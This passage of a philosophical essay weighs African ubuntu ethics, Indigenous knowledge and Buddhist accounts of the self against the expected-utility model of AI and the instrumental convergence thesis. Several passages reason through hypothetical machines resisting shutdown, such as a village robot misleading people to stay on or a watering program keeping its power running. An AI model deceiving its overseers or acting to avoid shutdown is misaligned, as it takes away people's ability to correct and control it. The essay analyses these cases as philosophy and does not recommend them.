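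*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022) develops the first premise. Russell and Norvig's textbook classifies AI systems by whether they think or act, and whether they do so in a human-like or a rational way. Dignum argues that all of these approaches treat a system as an individual that reasons, in keeping with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Such a system can adapt to its surroundings but mostly doesn't account for how its own actions change them. A navigation app, for example, might block a quiet street by sending every driver down it. Dignum would add collective reasoning to the human-like and rational kinds, and add "change" to "think" and "act" in the list of what AI does.

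But "rational" has two meanings here. In much European philosophy, reason is what gives human beings their special worth, while in decision theory an agent is rational if its preferences are consistent and its actions serve them. AI researchers adopted the second idea, but it is harder to show that they adopted the first, since a chess program is a rational agent by the textbook's standard and its programmers don't regard it as a person. Dignum also describes rational agents as acting in their own perceived interests, which the expected-utility axioms do not require.

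Mhlambi's second premise has good historical support. Jecker and colleagues describe how philosophers equated personhood with high intellect and self-control, then used that standard to exclude women, people who were not white, and people with cognitive impairments. This history is a strong reason not to use rationality as the test of whose interests count, but it is not evidence about how a machine with a goal would behave.

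A relational test can exclude people too. Menkiti's account leaves out infants. According to Wright's (2020) research summary of Mhlambi's paper, Mhlambi holds that people maintain their personhood by serving their community. Someone who damages social progress, social harmony or human dignity can lose it, and may later regain it. Whoever decides what counts as harmony therefore has considerable power over everyone else. Gyekye's version avoids this danger because people remain persons however badly they behave, but it does so by keeping reason and moral capacity among the criteria for personhood.

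Mhlambi's conclusion mainly concerns how people build and use AI. He objects to companies that watch people in order to predict and steer their behaviour, and to predictive policing, which treats a person as a set of data points apart from their community. He accepts that an approach based on ubuntu would be slow, since a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

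Abeba Birhane's relational ethics has a similar target. *Automating Ambiguity* (2021) argues that complex human behaviour can't be predicted precisely, even in principle, because people are always changing and their behaviour depends on context. Birhane wants researchers to try to understand people before trying to predict them, and to pay most attention to those whom automated decisions harm. Her evidence includes an audit of ImageNet and Tiny Images, two large image datasets used to train AI. Tiny Images was withdrawn as a result. Her argument is a serious case against sorting people by algorithm, but a machine that predicts individuals poorly could still plan well enough to protect itself from being switched off.

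Jecker and colleagues apply a relational account of the person to two fictional robots. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, becomes the devoted companion of a sick girl. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and reasons well but has no close ties to anyone. Jecker and colleagues conclude that by the standards of ubuntu Klara is a person and Adam is not. Naidoo (2026) argues in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa* that machines can simulate human social life but do not share in it, which would rule out Klara as a person. Adam matters more for the prediction of instrumental convergence, because denying that he is a person does not remove any of his abilities, including any ability to acquire resources.

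### Metz's four objections to a maximizing machine

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, makes a more precise argument in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). Despite the title, he argues against utilitarianism, not expected-utility theory. Metz asks how designers should program self-driving cars, nursing robots and weapons. He regards these machines as tools, so when one does wrong he blames the people who made or released it. His four objections are that a utilitarian machine would violate human dignity, ignore the rights of groups, fail to put family first and rule out some kinds of self-sacrifice.

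Many African thinkers base human dignity on a vital force that comes from God, or on a person's place in a network of relationships. On either view, nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Metz imagines a self-driving car that can get two critically injured passengers to the hospital in time to save them only by running over a pedestrian. A utilitarian who only counted lives would kill the pedestrian, but Metz thinks the pedestrian's right to life forbids it.

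The objection about group rights concerns autonomous weapons. Suppose foreign powers enslave a small African people and force them to mine minerals that enrich a much larger population. If the benefits outweighed the suffering, a weapon programmed to maximize utility would fight for the enslavers. Metz argues that a weapon should help the enslaved people resist, however many others benefit from the mining.

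Metz illustrates the principle of family first with a household robot that can save either its owner's mother or a visitor. If the mother is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy, a utilitarian calculation may favour the visitor. On a characteristic African view, the robot should by default save the mother.

Metz's last objection is that utilitarianism can forbid self-sacrifice. This is less obvious, because the theory is known for demanding too much sacrifice. Metz imagines a hungry mother and son with one portion of food, which would do the mother slightly more good. Utilitarianism forbids her to give it to her son, though most people would think she may. Similarly, Metz argues that a parent should be free to set a care robot to save a sickly child before the parent in a fire.

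Metz uses African ethics because he thinks any long-lived tradition is likely to have noticed something that others missed. He does not argue that these values are right for Africa because Africans hold them. He says majorities can be wrong, as nineteenth-century Americans were about slavery. He also grants that followers of Kant would share his views on dignity and self-sacrifice, and he takes the argument about self-sacrifice partly from two American philosophers. Those two objections are therefore weak evidence of a cultural divide, though they may still be good objections.

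Three of the four are compatible with the expected-utility axioms. An agent can satisfy the axioms and still value its mother's life above a stranger's, a people's freedom above other people's wealth, or a child's life above its own. Dignity is harder to accommodate because it is a side constraint that forbids killing one person even to prevent several deaths.

Metz's argument also does not rule out that a capable machine would maximize expected utility. He urges designers not to build utilitarian cars or weapons, which presupposes that they could. He adds that if moral actions are always rational, his objections also cast doubt on utilitarianism as an account of rationality. But a machine could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense and still do what Metz condemns.

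### Promoting harmony and honouring it

People who agree that harmonious relationships matter most can still disagree about whether an agent should promote harmony or honour it. An agent promotes harmony by bringing about as much of it as possible, and honours it by respecting it in their own conduct, even when a breach would produce more harmony overall. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew this distinction in 1989, and Metz relies on it in *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022).

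Suppose a robot that helps a village settle disputes could reconcile three feuding families by forging a letter from a dead grandfather. A robot that promotes harmony would forge the letter if the expected gain in harmony was large enough. A robot that honours harmony would refuse, even if it had no honest way to reconcile the families, because deceiving people is itself a failure to relate to them properly.

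In *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, Christopher Woodard explains how Metz develops the idea of honouring. People in a communal relationship identify with one another, which means they think of themselves as a "we", enjoy belonging to it and coordinate their activities for one another's sake. They also show solidarity by trying to understand and sympathise with others and by acting to improve their lives. Metz gives the highest value to the capacity for such relationships, not to the relationships themselves, and holds that we must honour this capacity in each individual who has it. We therefore have duties not to damage it and positive duties to form friendly relationships and help others do so.

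Metz prefers honouring the relationships to promoting them because he thinks that if they were the highest good and we had to produce as many as possible, it could be right to sacrifice an innocent person to create more. He also tests his theory against sixteen moral judgements, some common worldwide and others that he considers widespread in sub-Saharan Africa. One rival is Gyekye's theory, in which right action promotes the common good within limits set by individual rights. Metz argues that it can't explain why it is wrong to fail to greet people, neglect local customs or create wealth from selfish motives.

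Woodard replies with a communal theory based on promoting good outcomes, which assumes that friendly communal relationships are a powerful cause of human well-being. Woodard evaluates whole practices by the results of many people taking part in them, an approach called collective consequentialism. Greeting elders, for instance, is part of a practice of showing respect, which is worth having because it makes people's lives go better. A person's reason to greet an elder is to take part in this practice, so the person doesn't need to calculate anything. If the practice made people worse off, they would have reason to reform or abandon it.

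Metz raised two objections to theories of this kind. The first is that they give the wrong explanation, because we greet people out of respect and not to raise general well-being. Woodard's distinction between the reason for an act and the reason for a practice answers much of this objection. The second is that no such theory appears in African philosophy. Woodard claims no expertise there, but notes that when Gyekye asked Akan people what "good" means, they listed deeds, habits and patterns of behaviour that their society valued for their effects on human well-being. These answers make it possible to read the Akan as collective consequentialists, though they do not prove it.

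Woodard also questions the foundation of Metz's theory. We usually value a capacity for what people can do with it, so it is unclear why the capacity for friendship should matter more than friendship. People can also use the same capacity to keep up a relationship that makes everyone in it miserable. Metz needs to explain why we should not support that use of it, and the obvious explanation is that the results are bad. But that explanation relies on the value of outcomes, which Metz designed his theory to avoid.

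Dignum's paper on AI moves between the two readings. It defines right actions as those that connect people, including by honouring communal relationships or promoting friendly ones. It then borrows a rule from clinical ethics, under which one may break an ethical principle if doing so would, on the balance of probabilities, improve communal relationships. A machine that followed this rule would weigh outcomes by their likelihood to decide when to break its other principles, which is close to the calculation that critics of expected utility want to avoid.

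The choice between the two readings affects the prediction that machines will resist being switched off. Suppose the villagers decide to turn off the robot that settles disputes. If the robot promotes harmony and expects to reconcile more families by staying on, it has a reason to mislead them and to gain more influence over the village. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have similar reasons. A robot that honours harmony would have a reason not to mislead the villagers. It might still want to stay on, because its duties to help people give it future aims, but its respect for the villagers would limit what it could do to stay on. Whether one can rewrite such a limit as a utility function is a separate question.

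A robot that followed Woodard's theory would fall somewhere between these two. It would work out which practice would be best if everyone took part, and do its share. The best practice might well be one in which no machine deceives its owners, even when a single deception would do some good. But which practice is best depends on what actually makes people's lives better, so the robot's restraint from deception is less secure than in Metz's theory.

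### Metaphysics, slogans and nostalgia

Metz holds that no moral conclusion follows from claims about what exists, which would let him keep the ethics of ubuntu without its metaphysics. Flikschuh (2025), who wants to take African thought more seriously, objects in *How not to ground an African moral theory* that Metz does moral metaphysics himself when he derives a person's moral status from a property that confers value, and asks whether he rejects all metaphysical foundations or only African ones. Metz could answer that people of any religion can recognise a capacity for friendship, while only some believe in vital force. That would explain why his theory might persuade more people, but it would not show that ethics can do without metaphysics. The objection matters for AI because a critic who borrows only the duties of ubuntu gives up Ramose's challenge to the boundary between agent and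 environment.

A different complaint is that writers on AI ethics often use ubuntu as a slogan. According to Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a blog post that the University of Cape Town republished, these writers often list problems such as bias or data extraction and introduce ubuntu as a source of care and solidarity, but don't explain what anyone should do differently.

The post also gives exceptions, one of which is data privacy. Standard privacy rules let each person consent to the use of their own data, but data about one person often reveals something about others, as when a genetic test exposes a relative's risk of disease. A relational view therefore supports collective control over data. The post also praises work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who make the relational approach more than a slogan by applying it to the ubuntu tradition itself. They criticise patriarchal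 readings of ubuntu and draw attention to the harm that mining and electronic waste do to African women.

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that ubuntu is clear enough to guide engineers, or that it represents the continent. Yilma examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda and found that none mentions ubuntu. Only Benin's contains similar values, such as solidarity and peace, but doesn't explain how to apply them. Yilma also cites Matolino and Kwindingwi's argument that industry and modern life have displaced the small communities in which ubuntu made sense. Conflict, corruption and attacks on African migrants in South Africa are further reasons to suspect that its advocates romanticize the past.

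These points count against anyone who presents ubuntu as what Africans in general believe and practise. They count less against Metz, who calls a value African if it has been prominent in the region for a long time, even if not everyone there holds it and some people elsewhere do. His theory is also far more specific than the sayings Yilma finds vague. People's failure to live up to an ideal doesn't show that the ideal is mistaken. Government strategies are weak evidence of popular morality, since officials often modelled them on documents from international bodies. Yilma notes that South Africa's final constitution dropped the interim constitution's reference to ubuntu, but several Constitutional Court judges appealed to ubuntu when the court abolished the death penalty in 1995.

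Dorothea Gädeke asks what relational theories have in common if the label covers African, feminist, Chinese and perhaps Marxist and Christian thought. The more traditions the label covers, the less it supports a division between the West and everyone else. This weakens the cultural form of the content claim, but critics from any of these traditions could still object that the expected-utility model neglects relationships.

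### Ubuntu and existential risk

Some relational writers are wary of advanced AI, but Kassa (2025), in *Ancient Wisdom, African Philosophy, and Future Technology*, uses ubuntu to argue against a moratorium on AI. Kassa combines ubuntu with ancient Egyptian (Kemetic) thought, in which the divine, humanity and the cosmos form one whole under *ma'at*, or order. Kassa argues that in both traditions technology is part of this whole. People have depended on technology since they first made stone tools, and it depends on them. Kassa traces the fear that AI will seize control to a fragmented view of reality that treats technology as a separate object for people to exploit. Kassa proposes correcting that view rather than holding technology back, which could harm the people who rely on it.

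This is a form of the dependence claim, since it makes the danger a product of one culture's way of seeing things. But something can be part of an interconnected whole and still be dangerous. Kassa suggests that without stone tools, other animals might have hunted early humans to extinction, and those predators belonged to the same whole. Kassa also accepts that technical systems can develop their own momentum and override their makers' intentions, which is much of what supporters of a moratorium fear. Whether a particular machine would resist being switched off depends on its goals and abilities, and neither would change just because its users understood the cosmos better.

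Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same tradition. *Ubuntu of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article in The Jordan Times, argues that if "I am because we are", then a technology that threatens humanity as a whole threatens each person in it. It proposes a new ubuntu approach to governing AI worldwide. Mhlambi is willing to build AI slowly, until the people it affects can agree, which is also hard to reconcile with Kassa's opposition to restraint.

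## The argument from Indigenous knowledge and from Buddhist accounts of the self

Most writers on ubuntu ask who counts as a person. Researchers who draw on Indigenous knowledge have more directly questioned the definition of intelligence, and Buddhist writers have questioned the idea that an agent has a self to preserve.

### What computing takes for granted

The most detailed Indigenous critique is *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024), which sets out a research program of the same name. Jason Edward Lewis, who is Hawaiian and Samoan and teaches computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, leads the program with Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist at Massey University in New Zealand. *Abundant intelligences* argues that AI's ethical failures follow from a problem with its epistemology, its account of what knowledge is and how anyone acquires it.

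Lewis and colleagues find five assumptions built into computing: that the user is an individual, that this individual puts her own well-being first, that culture is a by-product of more basic things, that one can separate a text from its context, and that only rational, instrumental thinking produces useful knowledge. On their account, engineers favour the ways of thinking easiest to compute, such as binary or goal-oriented ones, and then overlook trust, care and community, which Lewis and colleagues consider fundamental to how intelligence works.

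The assumptions about the user concern the people a system serves, not how the system chooses. A calendar program might let each person book their own time but have no way to record a family's decision to keep Sundays free. Its design treats users as individuals, but the program may have no goals of its own. Only the assumption about instrumental thinking comes close to the model behind the predictions about dangerous AI. The list is also a diagnosis rather than a survey result.

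Lewis was blunter in *Indigenous-Led AI*, an article by the New Frontiers in Research Fund, the program's Canadian funder. He said that AI research reduces intelligence to "a rational, goal-seeking, self-serving agent", and that all the cultures involved would see such a person as selfish, foolish and not intelligent.

This remark treats steady pursuit of a goal and self-interest as one trait, but a person can have the first without the second. A grandmother who spends twenty years bringing a language back to her village pursues a goal as steadily as any chess engine, and her neighbours would hardly call her a fool for it. Self-serving people are the ones who look foolish, and the expected-utility axioms don't require self-interest. The remark is better evidence about the word "intelligent", which in these communities seems to include good judgement about how to live with others.

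Lewis and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to Legg and Hutter's definition, on which intelligence is success at reaching goals in many environments. They like that it depends on the interplay between an agent and its surroundings, but say it still makes intelligence the property of a single, self-contained agent and ignores the relations that existed before the agent arrived. A fisher, for example, may read a reef well because earlier generations named its currents and passed the names on in songs. Legg and Hutter would credit the fisher with the skill and treat the songs as part of the environment, whereas on the relational view the skill never belonged to the fisher alone.

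Lewis and colleagues also object to the origins of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter cite a 1994 statement by Linda Gottfredson that described intelligence as a general ability to reason, plan and learn, and also compared the average IQ of racial groups. Gottfredson sent it to 131 researchers, and 52 signed it. According to Lewis and colleagues, 20 of the signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main sponsor of studies meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior. That history is a good reason to distrust rankings of people by intelligence, but a weaker reason to distrust Legg and Hutter's formula, which uses no IQ test and draws on several psychologists' definitions besides Gottfredson's.

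### Land, plants and machines as relatives

The word "abundant" in the program's name refers to three practices: regeneration, or leaving more for future generations than one takes; generosity towards the other beings in a place; and reciprocity, since people and those beings sustain one another. Abundance is the opposite of what Lewis and colleagues call a scarcity mindset, which leads people to extract and exploit.

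These ideas are easier to grasp in *Making Kin with the Machines*, an earlier essay in which Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) ask whether people should treat AI systems as relatives. Three of the four authors each draw on the thought of one Indigenous nation. They warn that there is no single Indigenous epistemology, and that none of them speaks for their own community, let alone for all Indigenous peoples.

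Noelani Arista's part is Hawaiian and begins with the story of Hāloa. The sky father Wākea and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who generated the stars, had a stillborn son, Hāloa. The kalo plant, or taro, the main food of the Hawaiian people, grew from his buried body. A second son received the same name, and the elder brother, as the plant, has fed the younger one's people ever since. Hawaiians care for the elder brother in return. They don't argue at meals when poi, which is pounded kalo, is on the table.

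Arista draws the standard of *pono* from the story. *Pono* means what is correct, balanced and beneficial, and one can judge it only by the health of the land and the people together, so a gain for one at the other's expense is not *pono*. Arista thinks AI currently fails this test because people imagine it as a tool or slave that adds to the power and wealth of its developers. She suggests calling it *ʻĀIna*, a play on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, and treating it as people should treat whatever feeds them.

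The Hawaiian branch of Abundant Intelligences plans to apply such ideas to soil. According to Lewis and colleagues, existing AI tools for farmers are designed for extractive productivity. Such a tool might recommend a third crop this year because the field can bear it. The Hawaiian team wants tools that combine soil science with Hawaiian knowledge and support a reciprocal relationship between people and soil. These tools might recommend letting the field rest instead.

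Archer Pechawis writes as a Plains Cree person. The Plains Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate, for instance, and a radio is inanimate, but neither category is better, and both have a place in the circle of kinship, *wahkohtowin*. In early 2018, Pechawis raised the idea of admitting AI systems to this circle at a dinner with mostly Native friends from several nations. Most were against it, some vehemently, and one guest later explained that AI had already advanced as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree keeper of language and knowledge, said he would accept an AI as kin with a proviso, which he explained by saying that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

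Suzanne Kite's section on Lakota thought describes stones as ancestors that see, know and speak. Computers are made of materials from the earth, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the stones and with the mines they came from. Kite describes the *huŋká* ceremony, in which two people become relatives. Anyone entering into it should give away everything they own for the occasion. Kite says she isn't arguing about which beings show enough intelligence to deserve relationships, because Lakota thought makes that question irrelevant.

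A wider group of Indigenous researchers from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific took up the discussion in two workshops in Hawaii, which led to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). "Protocol" here means guidelines for starting and maintaining relationships, whether with people, animals, rocks or wind. The group argues that developers who think they are building a product are in fact building a relationship that they should look after. It chose to publish essays, designs, artworks and poems side by side instead of agreeing on one statement.

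Views vary even more outside the group. In *An Urgent Message on Artificial Intelligence from the Kogui People*, which Campbell (2026) published, two Kogui speakers from the mountains of northern Colombia start from thought rather than from kinship or protocol. They hold that everything exists in a living thought, Aluna, before it takes material form. These writers share a concern for relationships that reach beyond human beings, but they disagree about whether a machine can be a relative, so anyone who cites "the Indigenous view" of AI has to say whose view they mean.

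### Three readings of the charge

Critics who say that AI research has the wrong idea of intelligence could mean that people should value intelligence differently, that the usual definition is inaccurate, or that a machine designed around a different idea of intelligence would behave differently. Only the last claim bears directly on the prediction that machines will seek survival and resources.

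The texts most strongly support the claim about value. Lewis's foolish person, Arista's *pono* and the farm tool that lets a field rest all concern which traits to admire and which machines to build. Bostrom could accept this, since a swindler can be very good at prediction and planning without being admirable or wise.

Lewis and colleagues clearly also consider the usual definition mistaken. In a November 2026 piece in *Science*, Running Horse Collin, an Oglala Lakota scholar, makes a related argument, which Coyne (2026) quotes at length to attack it in *Is indigenous science really science?* Running Horse Collin says that in Lakota science, research must serve to preserve all life, and that there is no "right answer" without an ethical purpose and process. On that view, one can't measure a system's intelligence before asking what its goals are. This conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality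 thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, replies that folk beliefs become scientific knowledge only when someone tests them. English milkmaids believed that cowpox protected them from smallpox, and Edward Jenner made the belief part of medicine by testing it. Testing is a reasonable standard for a claim about what a plant cures, but it is less useful against a proposal about what should count as intelligence, which no experiment could settle.

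But redefining intelligence wouldn't remove the danger either. Suppose everyone agreed that a machine devoted to counting grains of sand is not intelligent, because its purpose is worthless. It could still predict and plan. People would need another word for that ability, such as cunning, and Bostrom's argument would apply to machines that had it.

Renaming does not answer the fisher's case as easily, because the fisher's skill seems to consist partly of relationships. Even so, depending on others to acquire a skill is different from depending on them to use it. A language model, for example, gets its abilities from text that many people wrote, but once trained, it can run on a computer that none of them knows about.

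*Making Kin with the Machines* predicts that today's assumptions will become fixed in the machines and shape their behaviour for decades, but the dependence claim needs a different prediction. Pechawis says he fears superintelligences that work for governments and corporations and act on the values behind genocide and environmental collapse, rather than rogue ones that destroy humanity. He therefore expects a machine's conduct to depend on its makers' values, which is plausible. The instrumental convergence thesis, however, concerns what stays the same when values change. A critic who wants to refute it has to explain why a machine with Lakota or Hawaiian values would not also need to keep running and to have resources.

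Lewis and colleagues come closest to an explanation in their plan to develop groups of interacting AI agents that are driven by "consensus-based goals" and learn by observing how others behave. If such an agent could act only on goals that the others accepted, it might have no goal left to defend once they agreed to switch it off. Whether this would work depends on how the agents reach consensus and whether one of them could gain by manipulating the rest.

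### What the program has built

By December 2026 there was still no such system to examine. The program's grant of more than $22 million runs from March 2023 to February 2029. According to the Abundant Intelligences website, the first two years are for bringing different kinds of knowledge together and the next two are for imagining future systems. Technical work becomes the main focus only in the last two years, which begin in March 2027. In The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI*, Lewis said the team had spent most of a year "putting the plumbing in place", meaning hiring staff and writing policies.

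In July 2026, the program and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, held a conference where people from Mila's own course for Indigenous developers presented their projects, including working software. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes a tool that analyses the cumulative effects of land developments, a dental care app and a platform for schoolteachers. Each runs within the community that uses it, and no data leave that community's network. This gives communities control over their data, but the projects don't test whether relational values change how an autonomous agent pursues a goal.

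Much Indigenous knowledge lives in songs, dances and stories and resists abstraction, but the method Lewis and colleagues propose includes translating it into a machine-readable form. They admit that the two may prove too hard to combine, or that combining them may not change AI research in the way they hope. They think it is worth trying partly to find out where the limits are.

### A goal of reciprocity

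Defenders of Legg and Hutter answer the relational objection by arguing that the measure leaves the goal open, since a designer can attach the reward to anything. The farm tool could earn a high reward only when the harvest is good and the soil is richer than the year before. A tool that managed this on many kinds of land, in droughts and in floods, would score well. On this view, reciprocity is one more goal at which an agent can be more or less competent.

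This answers the complaint that the definition favours selfish agents, but not the complaint about the boundary. Somebody still has to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment before anyone can calculate a score. The reward also passes only from the environment to the agent, under a fixed rule. In the *huŋká* ceremony, both people take on obligations, and each changes what counts as doing well for the other. One could model this by putting one person inside the agent and the other in the environment, or by treating the pair as a single agent. The mathematics works either way and gives no reason to prefer one division.

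The choice of what counts as the agent can matter for the prediction about survival. If the agent is the whole farming community, including its machine, then the community has a reason to keep itself going but no general reason to keep that machine, which it may replace like a worn spade. But describing the community as the agent does not change how the machine works. If the machine forms its own plans and carries them out without the others, it has its own reason to stay on, whatever the community calls it. The relational description is accurate only if engineers have built the machine so that its choices are actually made through other people.

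### The Buddhist argument about the self

Buddhist philosophy raises a doubt about what lies inside the boundary. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) combines Buddhist studies with biology and computer science, and argues that care drives intelligence.

Doctor and colleagues start their argument about the self from ordinary experience, in which people take themselves to be single, lasting subjects who control what they do. From that point of view, their own welfare naturally seems to deserve special attention. According to Buddhist analysis, there is no such subject, only processes that keep changing and depend on one another. Doctor and colleagues illustrate the lack of a controller by arguing that perfect control over one's next thought would require knowing it in advance, which would mean having already thought it. Once a person understands that no lasting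 individual "must survive and prevail", they no longer have grounds for putting themselves first. According to the tradition, they then care for all beings as strongly as they used to care for themselves.

Doctor and colleagues use "stress" to mean the gap between a system's present state and its best state, and offer the word as a translation of *duḥkha*, the Buddhist term usually rendered as suffering. They define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. They compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue across space and time. A bacterium manages the sugar around it, while a dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. A human can work for things that will happen after they die.

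The bodhisattva, who vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, is at the far end of this scale. The vow has no limit in space or time, so Doctor and colleagues see it as a link to unlimited intelligence and as a design principle for AI. This argument moves too quickly from aims to abilities. The vow may motivate someone to learn, but a person who has just taken it can do no more than the day before. Doctor and colleagues partly acknowledge this by distinguishing the limits of what an agent cares about from the limits of what it can reach.

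Doctor and colleagues also keep the standard model's view of the agent as an optimizer, though they change what it tries to improve. They liken stress to negative reward in reinforcement learning, and say that reducing stress can stand for optimizing any well-defined goal.

### Staying on without a self

On this argument, people who predict that machines will resist being switched off may be projecting a human illusion. People fear death because they believe in a self that death would end. A program has no such belief unless somebody builds it in, so it should have nothing to protect.

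The reply is that an agent needs no sense of self to work out that its task will fail if it is switched off. For example, a program that waters seedlings might have a model of the greenhouse in which the valves stay shut when a certain computer has no power. The program searches for a plan that keeps the seedlings alive. They die in every plan where that computer loses power at noon, so the program prefers plans where the power stays on. It doesn't need to represent the computer as "me" or regard its own end as a loss. Doctor and colleagues accept the main premise of this reply, since they say that pursuing a goal doesn't require a high level of self-awareness.

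The Buddhist argument therefore counts against survival as a final goal, but Bostrom's thesis concerns survival as a means to other goals. Bostrom also already allowed for software agents with no separate selves.

The bodhisattva is a good example of instrumental reasoning. In the account by Doctor and colleagues, a bodhisattva seeks omniscience in order to help all beings, and Bostrom lists improving one's own thinking as a convergent means. A machine that vowed to help all beings would never finish its work, so it would usually have more reason to keep running than a machine that wanted only a few paperclips. It might still give up its existence for others, as a future Buddha does in a well-known Buddhist story when he feeds his body to a starving tigress. But any agent that values survival only as a means would give up its existence when its death served its goal better than its life.

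Freedom from self-interest also doesn't guarantee good aims. Doctor and colleagues read Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, as wanting nothing for himself, only that no being anywhere should awaken. They rank his intelligence below the bodhisattva's because he only wants to keep things as they are, while the bodhisattva seeks endless change. This ranking seems doubtful, since preventing every awakening would require noticing each one as it began. Even if the ranking is right, a selfless machine with a harmful goal would be dangerous well before it reached the top of the scale of intelligence.

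A machine with no belief in a lasting self should at least have no reason to object if its owners replaced it with a better one that would care for the same beings. An ordinary maximizer would not object either, provided that the new machine served its goal equally well. The case is harder if the owners want the work itself to stop. They are sentient beings too, so a bodhisattva machine would care about the distress its refusal would cause them, but it would have to weigh that distress against the needs of everyone it still hoped to help.

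A more radical version of the argument would give up fixed goals along with the self. Doctor and colleagues contrast intelligence as care, which they stress is spontaneous, with the ability to control events to reach predefined goals. They ask whether one should dissolve goals, which would dissolve the self, or enlarge them to improve others' lives, as they associate with the bodhisattva. A machine whose goals had dissolved would have no reason to resist being switched off, but also none to relieve anyone's suffering.

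## Fieldwork and experiments on how people in different societies choose

Proverbs, ceremonies and scriptures show what a tradition admires, but they are weaker evidence of how its members choose, since people who praise generosity may still bargain hard. Anthropologists and economists have observed and tested people's choices directly in rice villages, hunting camps and universities. Their findings bear on the content claim because the expected-utility model can also be used to describe behaviour, and people outside the West may or may not fit that description.

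### The dispute over whether everyone economizes

In the 1940s and 1950s the economic historian Karl Polanyi separated two meanings of the word "economic". The formal meaning is the logic of choosing between different uses of scarce means, and the substantive meaning is how people make a living from nature and from one another. Every society has an economy in the substantive sense, but Polanyi held that only market societies run theirs by the formal logic. In other societies, he argued, kinship, religion and politics largely determine who works and who eats. In the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, a man grew yams for his sister's household because he was her brother, and nobody set a price on them. Anthropologists who sided with Polanyi became known as substantivists.

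Marshall Sahlins gave the substantivists their most famous example in *Stone Age Economics* (1972). He used records from northern Australia and the Kalahari to argue that hunter-gatherers spent only three to five hours a day getting food and rested for much of the remaining time. He called them the original affluent society because they wanted little and could easily get it. On this account, the economist's starting assumption of unlimited wants and scarce means describes one kind of society rather than people in general. Later researchers objected that the figures came from small groups over short periods and left out much of the work of preparing food.

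The formalists, by contrast, held that everyone economizes. Robbins Burling argued in 1962 that people everywhere have limited time and energy and must choose how to use them, whether they want money, prestige, affection or rest. Scott Cook added in 1966 that the substantivists romanticized small societies, and that markets were quickly absorbing the societies their theory described.

A formalist can accept all of Sahlins's figures and still explain them as utility maximization. Hunters who take the afternoon off may value rest more than a second antelope. Sahlins pointed out that nomads have to carry whatever they own. A utility maximizer who moved camp every few weeks would therefore also turn down extra possessions, such as a third cooking pot.

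### Two accounts of the same peasants

The dispute became more concrete when two political scientists disagreed about rice farmers in Southeast Asia. In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), James Scott studied Burma and Vietnam under colonial rule. Many farmers there lived so close to hunger that one bad harvest could ruin them, so they preferred a reliable crop to one that yielded more on average. They also preferred paying landlords a share of each harvest to paying a fixed rent, which was due even in bad years. Scott argued that these farmers believed everyone had a right to subsistence, and expected landlords and richer neighbours to help in a bad year. Colonial governments broke this expectation by collecting fixed taxes through the Depression, which Scott thought helped explain the revolts of 1930 and 1931.

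Samuel Popkin replied in *The Rational Peasant* (1979) that Vietnamese villages had never protected the poor so well. Better-off families used village institutions to their own advantage, and villagers often left common projects to others when they could enjoy the benefits anyway. Religious and Communist movements won members partly by offering each member something useful. Popkin explicitly assumed that peasants weigh possible outcomes by their likelihood and choose what they believe will maximize their expected utility. He denied that this made them narrowly selfish, since they also cared about their families and sometimes about others.

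The choices of Scott's farmers mostly fit the expected-utility model, even though they look like evidence against it. Suppose a family needs 100 baskets of rice a year. A hardy variety yields 110 baskets every year. A richer variety yields 200 in two years out of three and 50 in the third, an average of 150. If going hungry on 50 baskets has a utility of 0, 110 baskets a utility of 0.9 and 200 baskets a utility of 1, the hardy variety has an expected utility of 0.9 and the richer one only about 0.67. By planting the hardy variety, the family maximizes expected utility even though it gives up an average of 40 baskets a year. Daniel Bernoulli's gambler was cautious for a similar reason.

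"Safety first" breaks the expected-utility axioms only if it means that a family would refuse even the tiniest extra risk of hunger, whatever it stood to gain. That refusal would violate continuity. Apart from that case, an expected-utility model can represent either side of Scott and Popkin's disagreement about what peasants wanted and how far they could rely on one another.

In *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2001), the anthropologist David Graeber argued that this flexibility was one reason the wider dispute stalled. In his view, formalists who claimed that people maximize wealth faced counterexamples everywhere, while those who let people maximize anything were saying only that people try to get what they want, which no observation could disprove. He also thought that substantivists could describe how institutions held a society together but had trouble explaining why individuals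 acted as they did.

Graeber's objection works against an observer who invents a goal to fit a single act, but it is weaker against one who watches several choices between fixed options. Suppose that on Monday apples cost one coin and pears two, and a shopper with ten coins buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four apples and two pears. On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and had two coins left over. If more fruit is always better and the shopper's tastes have not changed, no utility function fits both purchases. Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Experimenters can test it anywhere, provided they fix the options in advance.

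### Sharing money with a stranger

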